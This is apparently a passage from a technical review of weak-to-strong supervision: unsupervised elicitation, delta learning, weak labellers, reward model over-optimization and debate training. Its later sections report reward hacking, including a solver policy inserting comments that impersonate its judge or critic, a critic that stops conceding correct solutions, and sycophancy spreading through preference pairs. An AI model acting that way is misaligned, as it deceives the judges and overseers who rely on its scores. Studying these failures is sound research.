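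### Training a student on its own labels

If the student's knowledge does most of the work, a developer might try leaving out the labeller. This is called unsupervised elicitation. Its best-known form for language models comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, whose method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a dataset itself. It searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

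$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labels})-\text{number of contradictions}.$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ for question $x_i$ from the other labels, which suggests that the labels follow one idea the model understands. The penalty for contradictions prevents trivial solutions, such as calling every answer true. It applies, for instance, when "45 days" and "44 days" are both labelled true as answers to the same date question. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and the penalty.

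The search starts with about eight examples labelled at random. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the labels it has produced.

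The table compares accuracy, in per cent, after this training with the results of other labels. The last column gives the accuracy of a consistency probe on its own.

| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | Model's own labels | Consistency probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
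| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

Although the students were Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, their own labels were more useful than GPT-4o's on all three tasks. Anthropic also used a version of the method to label 5,000 preference pairs with a pretrained Claude Sonnet 4, and trained a reward model and then an assistant from those labels. A production reward model scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained from production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code.

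*Coherence* means that the model's answers are likely when taken together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that methods that optimize coherence are unsupervised only in their last step. The complete process is semi-supervised, because pre-training has already taught the model a lot about which answers belong together. These methods therefore can't recover a preference that pre-training gave the model no basis for. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this by labelling every poem that contained the word "sun" as better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

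### Later tests of unsupervised elicitation

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026) that much simpler methods work nearly as well on these datasets. They had the model label some examples, put those in the prompt when it labelled more, and removed contradictions. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91–99% of the gap between the model before fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

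When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points, while the model's own labels mostly brought no further gain and sometimes made training collapse. The researchers infer that large sets of correct labels teach the model new things that it cannot learn from its own labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on the preference task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They would have needed correct labels to identify the peak and stop there.

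They also found that the misconceptions task unexpectedly relied on ground truth, because its rule for spotting contradictions came from the correct labels. The rule required all the false answers to a question to receive the same label, such as London, Rome and Moscow for the biggest European city that is not a capital. A model that recognised one of them as false would then get the others right without knowing anything about them, so the 90.9% in the table may be too high.

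These datasets are also unusually favourable, with about equal numbers of true and false answers and few distracting patterns. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When they added a note that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. For political statements, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its correctness.

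Imbalanced data caused further problems. The researchers trained several methods on sets of computer commands in which 99% or 100% were safe, then paired malicious commands with safe ones and tested whether the methods ranked the malicious one as more suspicious. None of the methods that learned from this data ranked more than 75% of pairs correctly. A probe trained instead on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers, ranked 87% correctly with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

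Canavan and colleagues found that CCS, the probe behind the 0.93 result, was among the methods that followed political leaning. A weak labeller with the same leaning would also steer the probe towards it, and the agreement between labeller and probe would make the wrong labels look more reliable. The study did not test fine-tuning or methods that use weak labels, so its results do not directly measure the agents' methods.

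## Preference pairs written by models weaker than the student

Most of the weak labels described so far gave the student an answer to learn. A preference pair ranks two answers, and the ranking can be correct even when both are worse than what the student would have written. Geng and colleagues propose that such pairs can still improve the student. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, after the difference (delta) in quality between the two answers.

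Suppose a student model usually counts the days between two dates correctly, and two weaker models answer the same question with "44 days", which omits the leap day, and "33 days", which also omits the days in January. Training the student to imitate the 44-day answer would teach it to omit the leap day. Training it to prefer 44 to 33 rewards counting the days in January and gives no information about the leap day, because both answers omit it.

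Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that for some natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_w)>\mu(x,y_l)$, the chosen answer $y_w$ is no better than the student's own work, so SFT on it does harm or at best nothing, yet preference training on the pair takes the student beyond $\mu(x,y_w)$.

### The same answers as examples and as pairs

For a pilot test, Geng and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs with answers from many models. They removed all answers from models rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by SFT on the chosen answers or by DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

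| Student | Before training | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The larger student gained only 0.6 points from DPO, but it lost 7.8 points when it imitated the same answers.

In another test, the student never saw an answer better than its own. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, and its average rose to 64.3. When they reversed the pairs, the average fell to 63.2. The changes are small, but the reversal suggests that the gain came from the direction of the comparison rather than from preference training in general.

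### Eighty-one headings

In a toy experiment, "quality" meant the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
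| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The student had seen only answers with two or three headings but ended up with 81, far exceeding its data by the experiment's definition of quality. This should not have happened if the labeller ceiling applied to preference pairs.

The student trained with DPO turned nearly every word into a heading, far more than a reader would want. The preference pairs favoured more headings but didn't mark any number as enough, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. SFT on answers with three headings, by contrast, pulled the student towards three. The lack of a stopping point may do little harm for a skill such as arithmetic, because an answer can't be more than correct. But answers can always become longer, more heavily formatted or more agreeable, and although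 this may improve them at first, it eventually makes them worse.

### Matching a pipeline that used GPT-4o

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu 3, a full, openly documented post-training recipe for turning Llama base models into assistants. Its preference data came from large models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scored their answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter student, which had already been through SFT, but replaced the answers with those of two small models from the same family. They always marked the answer from the larger of the two as better. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the student started at 57.2.

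| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs worked as well as training on the original data. Labelling the larger model's response as the preferred one was accurate enough, since it matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of these pairs. A student trained on the same pairs relabelled by GPT-4o scored 62.9.

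The chosen model was stronger than the averages suggest, however. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1, while the student started at 31.2. It was behind the student on only four of the 11 benchmarks, and those four account for about 15% of the student's total gain. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from a model that was better than the student at the task being tested.

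The pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B are a cleaner test because that model outscored the student only on MATH. The student gained less from these pairs, but about 60% of the gain came from the other ten benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although the model that wrote the better answers in the pairs scored 66.2.

The student had also learned from strong teachers before it saw any of these pairs. Geng and colleagues note that its SFT data included answers written by people and by GPT-4o. They repeated the experiment with an OLMo 2 model, which again matched its original recipe (55.0 against 54.8), but that model had been through SFT too. The recipe therefore avoids strong supervision only in the preference stage. Weak pairs may mostly bring out skills the student already has, as Burns and colleagues suggested for weak labels in general. Testing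 whether they can also build skills would require starting from a model that had never learned from stronger answers.

### How good the chosen answer has to be

Geng and colleagues wanted to separate relative quality from absolute quality, so they made 21 datasets, one for each pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

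The student's final performance rose with the gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. For the full benefit, the chosen answers also had to be roughly as good as the student's own. Those from the 1.5B model, which was well below the student, still helped, but less than expected from the size of the gap. Above the student's level, better chosen answers added little. The weak pairs could match Tülu 3's, even though their chosen answers scored 3.98 against Tülu 3's 4.44, because both datasets were past the point where a larger gap or a better chosen answer made much difference.

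SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and stronger models' answers helped more. But DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen ones beat SFT on the 72B model's answers. The student had already been through SFT, which may have left less to gain from more of it, so this result does not show that DPO is better in general.

Training on correctly ranked pairs can also harm the student. The student ended up worse than it started when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. The researchers suspect that the student was unlearning good behaviour, because both answers were much better than its own.

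### Why the difference between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is just a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. It answers "yes" to every input on one side of the plane perpendicular to that direction. If the true rule is the unit vector $\theta^*$ and inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. Writing $\alpha$ for the cosine of that angle,

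$$\text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\alpha .$$

A student that is right 80% of the time has $\alpha_0\approx0.81$. Teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time have $\alpha_c\approx0.59$ and $\alpha_r\approx0.31$.

Both teachers label each input, and training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. When they agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student in the direction

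$$v=\theta_c-\theta_r,$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the two teachers' directions, scaled to length one. Moving towards the better teacher alone would tend to drag the student down to 70%. But the difference $v$ has a component of $0.59-0.31=0.28$ along the truth, and that component is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one, however poor both may be.

The rest of $v$ is error, and it can still do damage. Let $e_0$ and $e_v$ be the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are perpendicular to the truth. Training helps at first if

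$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle .$$

The left side is the useful signal, about 0.096 here. The right side is large only if the two teachers differ in a way that matches the student's existing mistakes. Mistakes that both teachers make equally, like the missing leap day, cancel out. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs with these accuracies will improve the student.

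The guarantee is only that the student improves, and the improvement can be tiny. If all three models' errors are unrelated, the student can reach at most about 80.2% accuracy under the same geometry. Training for too long would align the student with $v$ itself, which is right only 57% of the time, less often than either teacher. The gain is much larger when the teachers make the same kind of mistake and the weaker one makes more of it. If their errors lie in exactly the same direction, the student could reach about 87%. This may be one reason to take both answers from the same model family, although language models are far more complicated than this.

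### A small labeller that matched human labels

Delta learning treats the larger model's answer as the better one. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, instead had OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, judge existing pairs. They took about 100,000 pairs of chat replies that human raters had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained OPT-125M on half of these comparisons, and used it to label the other half. They then trained larger students on its labels, first by SFT on the chosen replies and then by DPO. For comparison, they trained other copies of the students on the human labels for the same pairs.

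A separate reward model scored the students' replies in place of human judges. OPT students of all four sizes, from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, scored slightly higher when trained on OPT-125M's labels than on human labels, as did Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma students. The smallest OPT student scored 4.84 with OPT-125M's labels, 4.63 with human labels and 4.52 with GPT-4's labels. When GPT-4 compared the replies directly, students trained on OPT-125M's labels and on human labels did about equally well.

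OPT-125M relied on human help, because it had learned the raters' preferences from tens of thousands of examples, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. The experiment shows that a small model can extend human judgements to more data. OPT-125M needed fewer of these judgements than the main test used. When it learned from human labels on a sixteenth of the data, the student scored 4.31, compared with 4.37 when the student trained on human labels directly.

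What makes the result surprising is that OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li explain this by looking at which pairs it got "wrong". Where it agreed with people, the chosen reply outscored the rejected one by 2.27 points on average. Where it disagreed, its choice was worse by only 0.36, and on 44.3% of those pairs its choice scored higher than the human one. The average gap over all pairs was therefore

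$$0.606\times2.27+0.394\times(-0.36)\approx1.23,$$

which is not far below the 1.52 of the human labels. The small model mostly disagreed with people where the choice hardly mattered.

To check this, the researchers flipped human labels at random until the same 60.6% remained unchanged. The table compares the results for the smallest student, which scored about 2.2 before training. The gaps for the randomly flipped and reversed labels are as expected from the average gap of the human labels.

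| Labels | Agreement with human labels | Average gap, chosen minus rejected | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 1.52 | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | 60.6% | 1.23 | 4.84 |
| Human, flipped at random | 60.6% | about 0.3 | 3.91 |
| OPT-125M, disagreements only | 0% | −0.36 | 4.01 |
| Human, all reversed | 0% | about −1.5 | 1.53 |

Two sets of labels were equally accurate, but the one with the larger average gap produced a much better student. Removing OPT-125M's disagreements did not help (4.78), while removing the random flips raised the score from 3.91 to 4.57. Unusually, the systematic errors did less harm than the random ones, because they were concentrated on near-ties.

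The gap does not explain all of the improvement, since the student trained only on disagreements still improved a lot. SFT on the chosen replies probably accounts for much of that student's improvement. Skipping SFT lowered the main result from 4.84 to 3.83. A raw pre-trained model can learn how to answer even from a slightly worse reply.

Burns and colleagues had much poorer results on preferences than Tao and Li, but the two studies used different measures. Tao and Li scored what the student wrote, while Burns and colleagues measured how often the student predicted the human verdict, which counts a near-tie as much as a clear case.

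### When DPO on weak comparisons fails

In Tao and Li's study, the pairs' labels came directly or indirectly from human answers, and in Geng's, strong teachers had prepared the student. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied unreliable supervision in both SFT and DPO. A small model wrote the answers for SFT, and a version of the same model chose between pairs of answers for DPO. The student, which was several times larger, wrote both answers in each pair.

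SFT still worked reasonably well, as it had for Burns and colleagues, and the students outperformed the small models they imitated. DPO then added little or nothing in any of four settings, which covered school mathematics, database queries and instructions that included unsafe requests. DPO did improve the same students when the researchers gave it perfectly accurate comparisons, so the problem was largely the quality of the small models' comparisons.

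Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a dilemma in choosing DPO's $\beta$. A small $\beta$ lets the student move far enough from its starting point to over-optimize against the critic's mistakes, while a large $\beta$ keeps it too close to unlearn the errors it picked up in SFT. Perfect comparisons would allow a small $\beta$, but weak ones don't. Versions of DPO designed for noisy labels didn't solve the problem, perhaps because most of them assume that labels are wrong at random.

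### Repairing the examples instead of the student

Their remedy, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses the same weak comparisons to improve the SFT data:

1. Split the SFT examples into two halves and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the weak critic whether each new answer is better than the old one.
4. Replace the old answers where the critic prefers the new ones, starting with its most confident verdicts and changing at most 15% of the data.
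5. Repeat with the updated data, and train the final student from scratch by SFT.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in examples it has trained on, but on new prompts it often does better than the labeller that wrote those examples. The critic is also necessary, because replacing old answers with new ones without comparing them made the students worse.

The critic only has to be right more often than wrong to improve the data. Suppose only the new answer is correct for 100 prompts and only the old answer is correct for another 100. A critic that is right 60% of the time accepts 60 corrections and 40 new mistakes, so the data gains 20 correct answers. Each wrong verdict puts one bad example into a large dataset, and the next student may not learn from that example, or a later round may correct it.

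The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for a 7-billion-parameter student with a 2-billion-parameter labeller and critic.

| Round | DPO | ILR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 37.4% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 34.1% | 37.9% |

ILR also did better in the other three settings. The gains are modest, and students trained on correct answers remained well ahead.

The researchers repeated the comparison with people who had one to two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute to compare two. One participant, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described a forest that does not appear on maps. Another participant later replaced this answer with a model's correct explanation. ILR again beat DPO, although the participants' comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable and the trial lasted only two rounds.

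### Did the comparisons point the right way?

The three studies are easier to reconcile by comparing whether, and by how much, the chosen answers were better on average than the rejected ones. In delta learning, a large difference in model size makes the chosen answers likely to be better before anyone judges a pair. In Tao and Li's data, the chosen answers were clearly better on average, despite the low agreement with people. Ye and colleagues' student wrote both answers in each pair, so the chosen answers could be better on average only if the critic picked the better ones. Their critic had also learned to tell correct answers from those of a partly trained small model, which is easier than choosing between two answers by a stronger student and quite a different task.

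Even so, DPO needs more than preference pairs that point in the right direction on average. The weak critic's verdicts steadily raised the accuracy of the SFT data in ILR, so they must have contained some useful signal. But when Ye and colleagues tried DPO on pairs that set the student's new answer against the small model's original one, much as ILR does, accuracy still fell from 36.3% to 34.8% over four rounds. A possible reason, based on the logistic-regression theorem, is that the useful difference between chosen and rejected answers has to outweigh their other differences, and repeated training exploits both.

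ILR may be more tolerant of labelling errors because SFT trains the student to reproduce a specific repaired answer. Training on a preference for three headings over two can push the student to use even more, because the comparison sets no upper limit.

### Delta learning in open models

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the use of delta learning on an open reasoning model that had already learned from the worked solutions of strong models, including DeepSeek R1. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the model worse. The developers instead paired those answers with ones from Qwen3 0.6B and used DPO. This raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 57.6 to 62.7 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench. Its score for following precise instructions fell slightly.

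This result supports the claim that a student can learn from contrast what it can no longer learn from imitation. It does not show whether weak data would work, because Qwen3 32B is a strong reasoning model. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without extended reasoning, the developers combined such pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and found that using both kinds worked better than using either alone.

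Preference pairs from a weaker model may improve a student even when the preferred solution is wrong and the rejected one is right. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of solutions from a 4-billion-parameter one. The larger model's accuracy in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, whichever of the two solutions was correct. Either the pairs conveyed something besides correctness, or direct preference optimization helped for some more general reason.

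The difference between the two models in a preference pair can also teach the student unwanted behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions it could answer, then challenged its correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. The delta-learning pairs prefer responses from Qwen3 32B to those from Qwen3 0.6B, so they also favour the model that gives in to such challenges more often, by a factor of over 20. Training on only these pairs gave a rate of 35%, and training on the same pairs reversed gave 0.6%.

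Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples in the data had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase, which again suggests that the student learned the difference between the two models more than the behaviour of either. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help. Geng and colleagues had seen a similar effect on safety. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into harmful answers than the 1.5B model, and the student's average resistance to such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after it learned to prefer the 3B model's answers. Training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the shared prompts probably caused part of the drop.

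Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that using one fixed pair of models makes this worse. If the chosen model shows some habit in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, then someone who looks only at that habit can guess which answer is the chosen one with accuracy

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r| .$$

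If the larger model's answer is always the chosen one, and the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models does not reduce this figure, and the student can lower its loss by learning to use bullet points instead of learning to give better answers.

In their experiments, this seems to have cancelled most of the benefit. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student gained 4.8 points on average from judged answers by many models, but lost 0.1 from single-pair data. Six other students also did worse with a single pair. Geng and colleagues had found no such disadvantage. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, but the two studies used different students and different pairs. In Geng's best dataset, the chosen answers were slightly shorter than the rejected ones on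 average, while in Curci's data, Qwen3 4B's answers were longer than Qwen3 0.6B's 82% of the time. Length cannot fully explain the disagreement, because pairs of OLMo 2 models with no such difference also gave poor results.

Curci and colleagues also drew the answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, and this helped three of the four students they tested. Gemma 2 2B's average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. When the stronger model differs from pair to pair, the models' individual habits partly cancel out, but a habit that stronger models share, such as giving in when a user challenges them, would remain.

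## Training a policy against a judge weaker than itself

In most of the experiments on preference pairs, the developers collected the pairs before training began, so the labeller's mistakes could do harm only through those pairs. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has no such limit, because the policy keeps writing new answers throughout training and learns to write more of whatever the judge overrates.

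Suppose a judge gives its highest score to any answer that ends with "I have checked this result", and one in 1,000 of the policy's ordinary answers ends this way. If a student is trained on the judge's labels for 1,000 ordinary answers, about one of those labels will reflect this mistake. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the developer samples $n$ answers to each question and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The chance that at least one of them ends with the sentence is $1-0.999^n$, which is 1% for 10 samples, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. A mistake that affects 0.1% of answers can therefore decide nearly every selection. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect with fewer samples per question, because each reward makes the sentence more common in the next batch.

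The pattern of the judge's errors matters more than their size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers correctly, so optimizing against it does no harm. Errors do harm when they favour something the policy can learn to produce. The paper cites a search over prompts that raised a model's score for its rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the expected wording, without making the model more precise at its task of finding defects.

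### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one. The labels were always correct by the large model's standard, so any errors came from how the smaller models learned it.

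Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The true reward, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad R=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. For best-of-$n$, the reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is 1.25 at $d=2.5$, a divergence of $d^2=6.25$. Since best-of-$n$ has a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per question. The gain would fall to zero at $d=5$, which would take about 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$,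 and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Larger reward models and more training data both led to higher true rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better. Its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, so the stronger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster. However, the researchers tried only two policy sizes, and they warn that the pattern may not hold once models can deliberately manipulate a judge.

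Random errors cannot explain the fall. If true quality and the judge's noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances $V_q$ and $V_z$, then an answer that scores $s$ points above average is on average better by

$$s\cdot\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_z}.$$

When the judge's errors vary as much as the true quality of the answers, half of any lead in score is real on average. The policy improves less than its scores suggest, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

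### What later studies added

Removing the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. But true quality does not always rise and then fall as optimization increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes work on selecting among sampled answers in which true quality could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a judge that reasons better is not necessarily harder to exploit.

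Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and limits the policy's divergence to $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

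$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. Moving a policy by a divergence of $K$ improves its answers roughly as much as choosing the best of $e^K$ answers. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the data contain no information about any others. Once $K$ passes $\log(2M)$, more optimization cannot raise the bound and may exploit the judge's errors. Ten times as much data raises the useful $K$ by only about 2.3. With $p=1$, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about 8 trillion comparisons.

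Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but did not train policies. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preferences, and the judges had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, $M$, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest judge, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The trend persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

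### Adding a critic to the training

More data makes a judge better but leaves it to evaluate each answer alone. In debate, a second model looks for faults in the answer and reports them to the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether this helps when the judge is weaker than the policy. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had been through supervised fine-tuning, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On competition-style mathematics problems, each round went as follows:

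1. The policy, acting as solver, writes a solution.
2. The same policy, acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the solver's final answer is correct.

If a share $r$ of the verdicts favours the solver, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. Training improves the policy in both roles at once. The researchers compared this method with training the solver on the judge's verdicts alone and with training it on the correct answers.

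They measured reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting its judge, through the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{b-ac}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,c(1-c)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers the judge accepts, $c$ is the share that are correct, and $b$ is the share that are accepted and correct. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The reward is then 72 out of 100, and the MCC is 0.61. If the policy becomes more persuasive without solving any more problems, the judge might accept 68 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. The reward would rise to 95 out of 100, while the MCC would fall to 0.15.

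The table gives the solver's accuracy on problems held out from training.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Reward kept rising while accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Reward rose less and accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The judge solved 66.7% of these problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that, but both judge-trained policies surpassed the judge's accuracy. The researchers report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, measured from the peak accuracy reached with the judge alone. Measured from the judge's own accuracy, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is about 0.56 for the judge alone and 0.76 for debate.

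These figures are the peak accuracy of each run, and a developer without correct answers could not tell when a run had reached its peak. Debate's 2-point advantage in peak accuracy therefore matters less than the fact that accuracy held up under debate.

With the judge alone, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks also worked on new problems. The gap between reward on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from correct answers, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem may need different mathematics.

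Two simpler remedies did worse than the ordinary judge. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy exploited it faster. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to more severe hacking later. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not train alongside the solver brought no improvement.

### Why the critic stopped improving

The researchers paired solvers and critics from different stages of training and found that the critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training, while the solver improved until about 40%. To find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, they held the solver fixed and trained only the critic, this time using correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading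 the judge of the correct verdict.

The critic could therefore recognise more mistakes than it could get the judge to act on. Kenton and colleagues did not establish whether this was because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge rarely changed its mind. The persuasion task was also harder than the critic's usual job, because the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

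The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Its prompt told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

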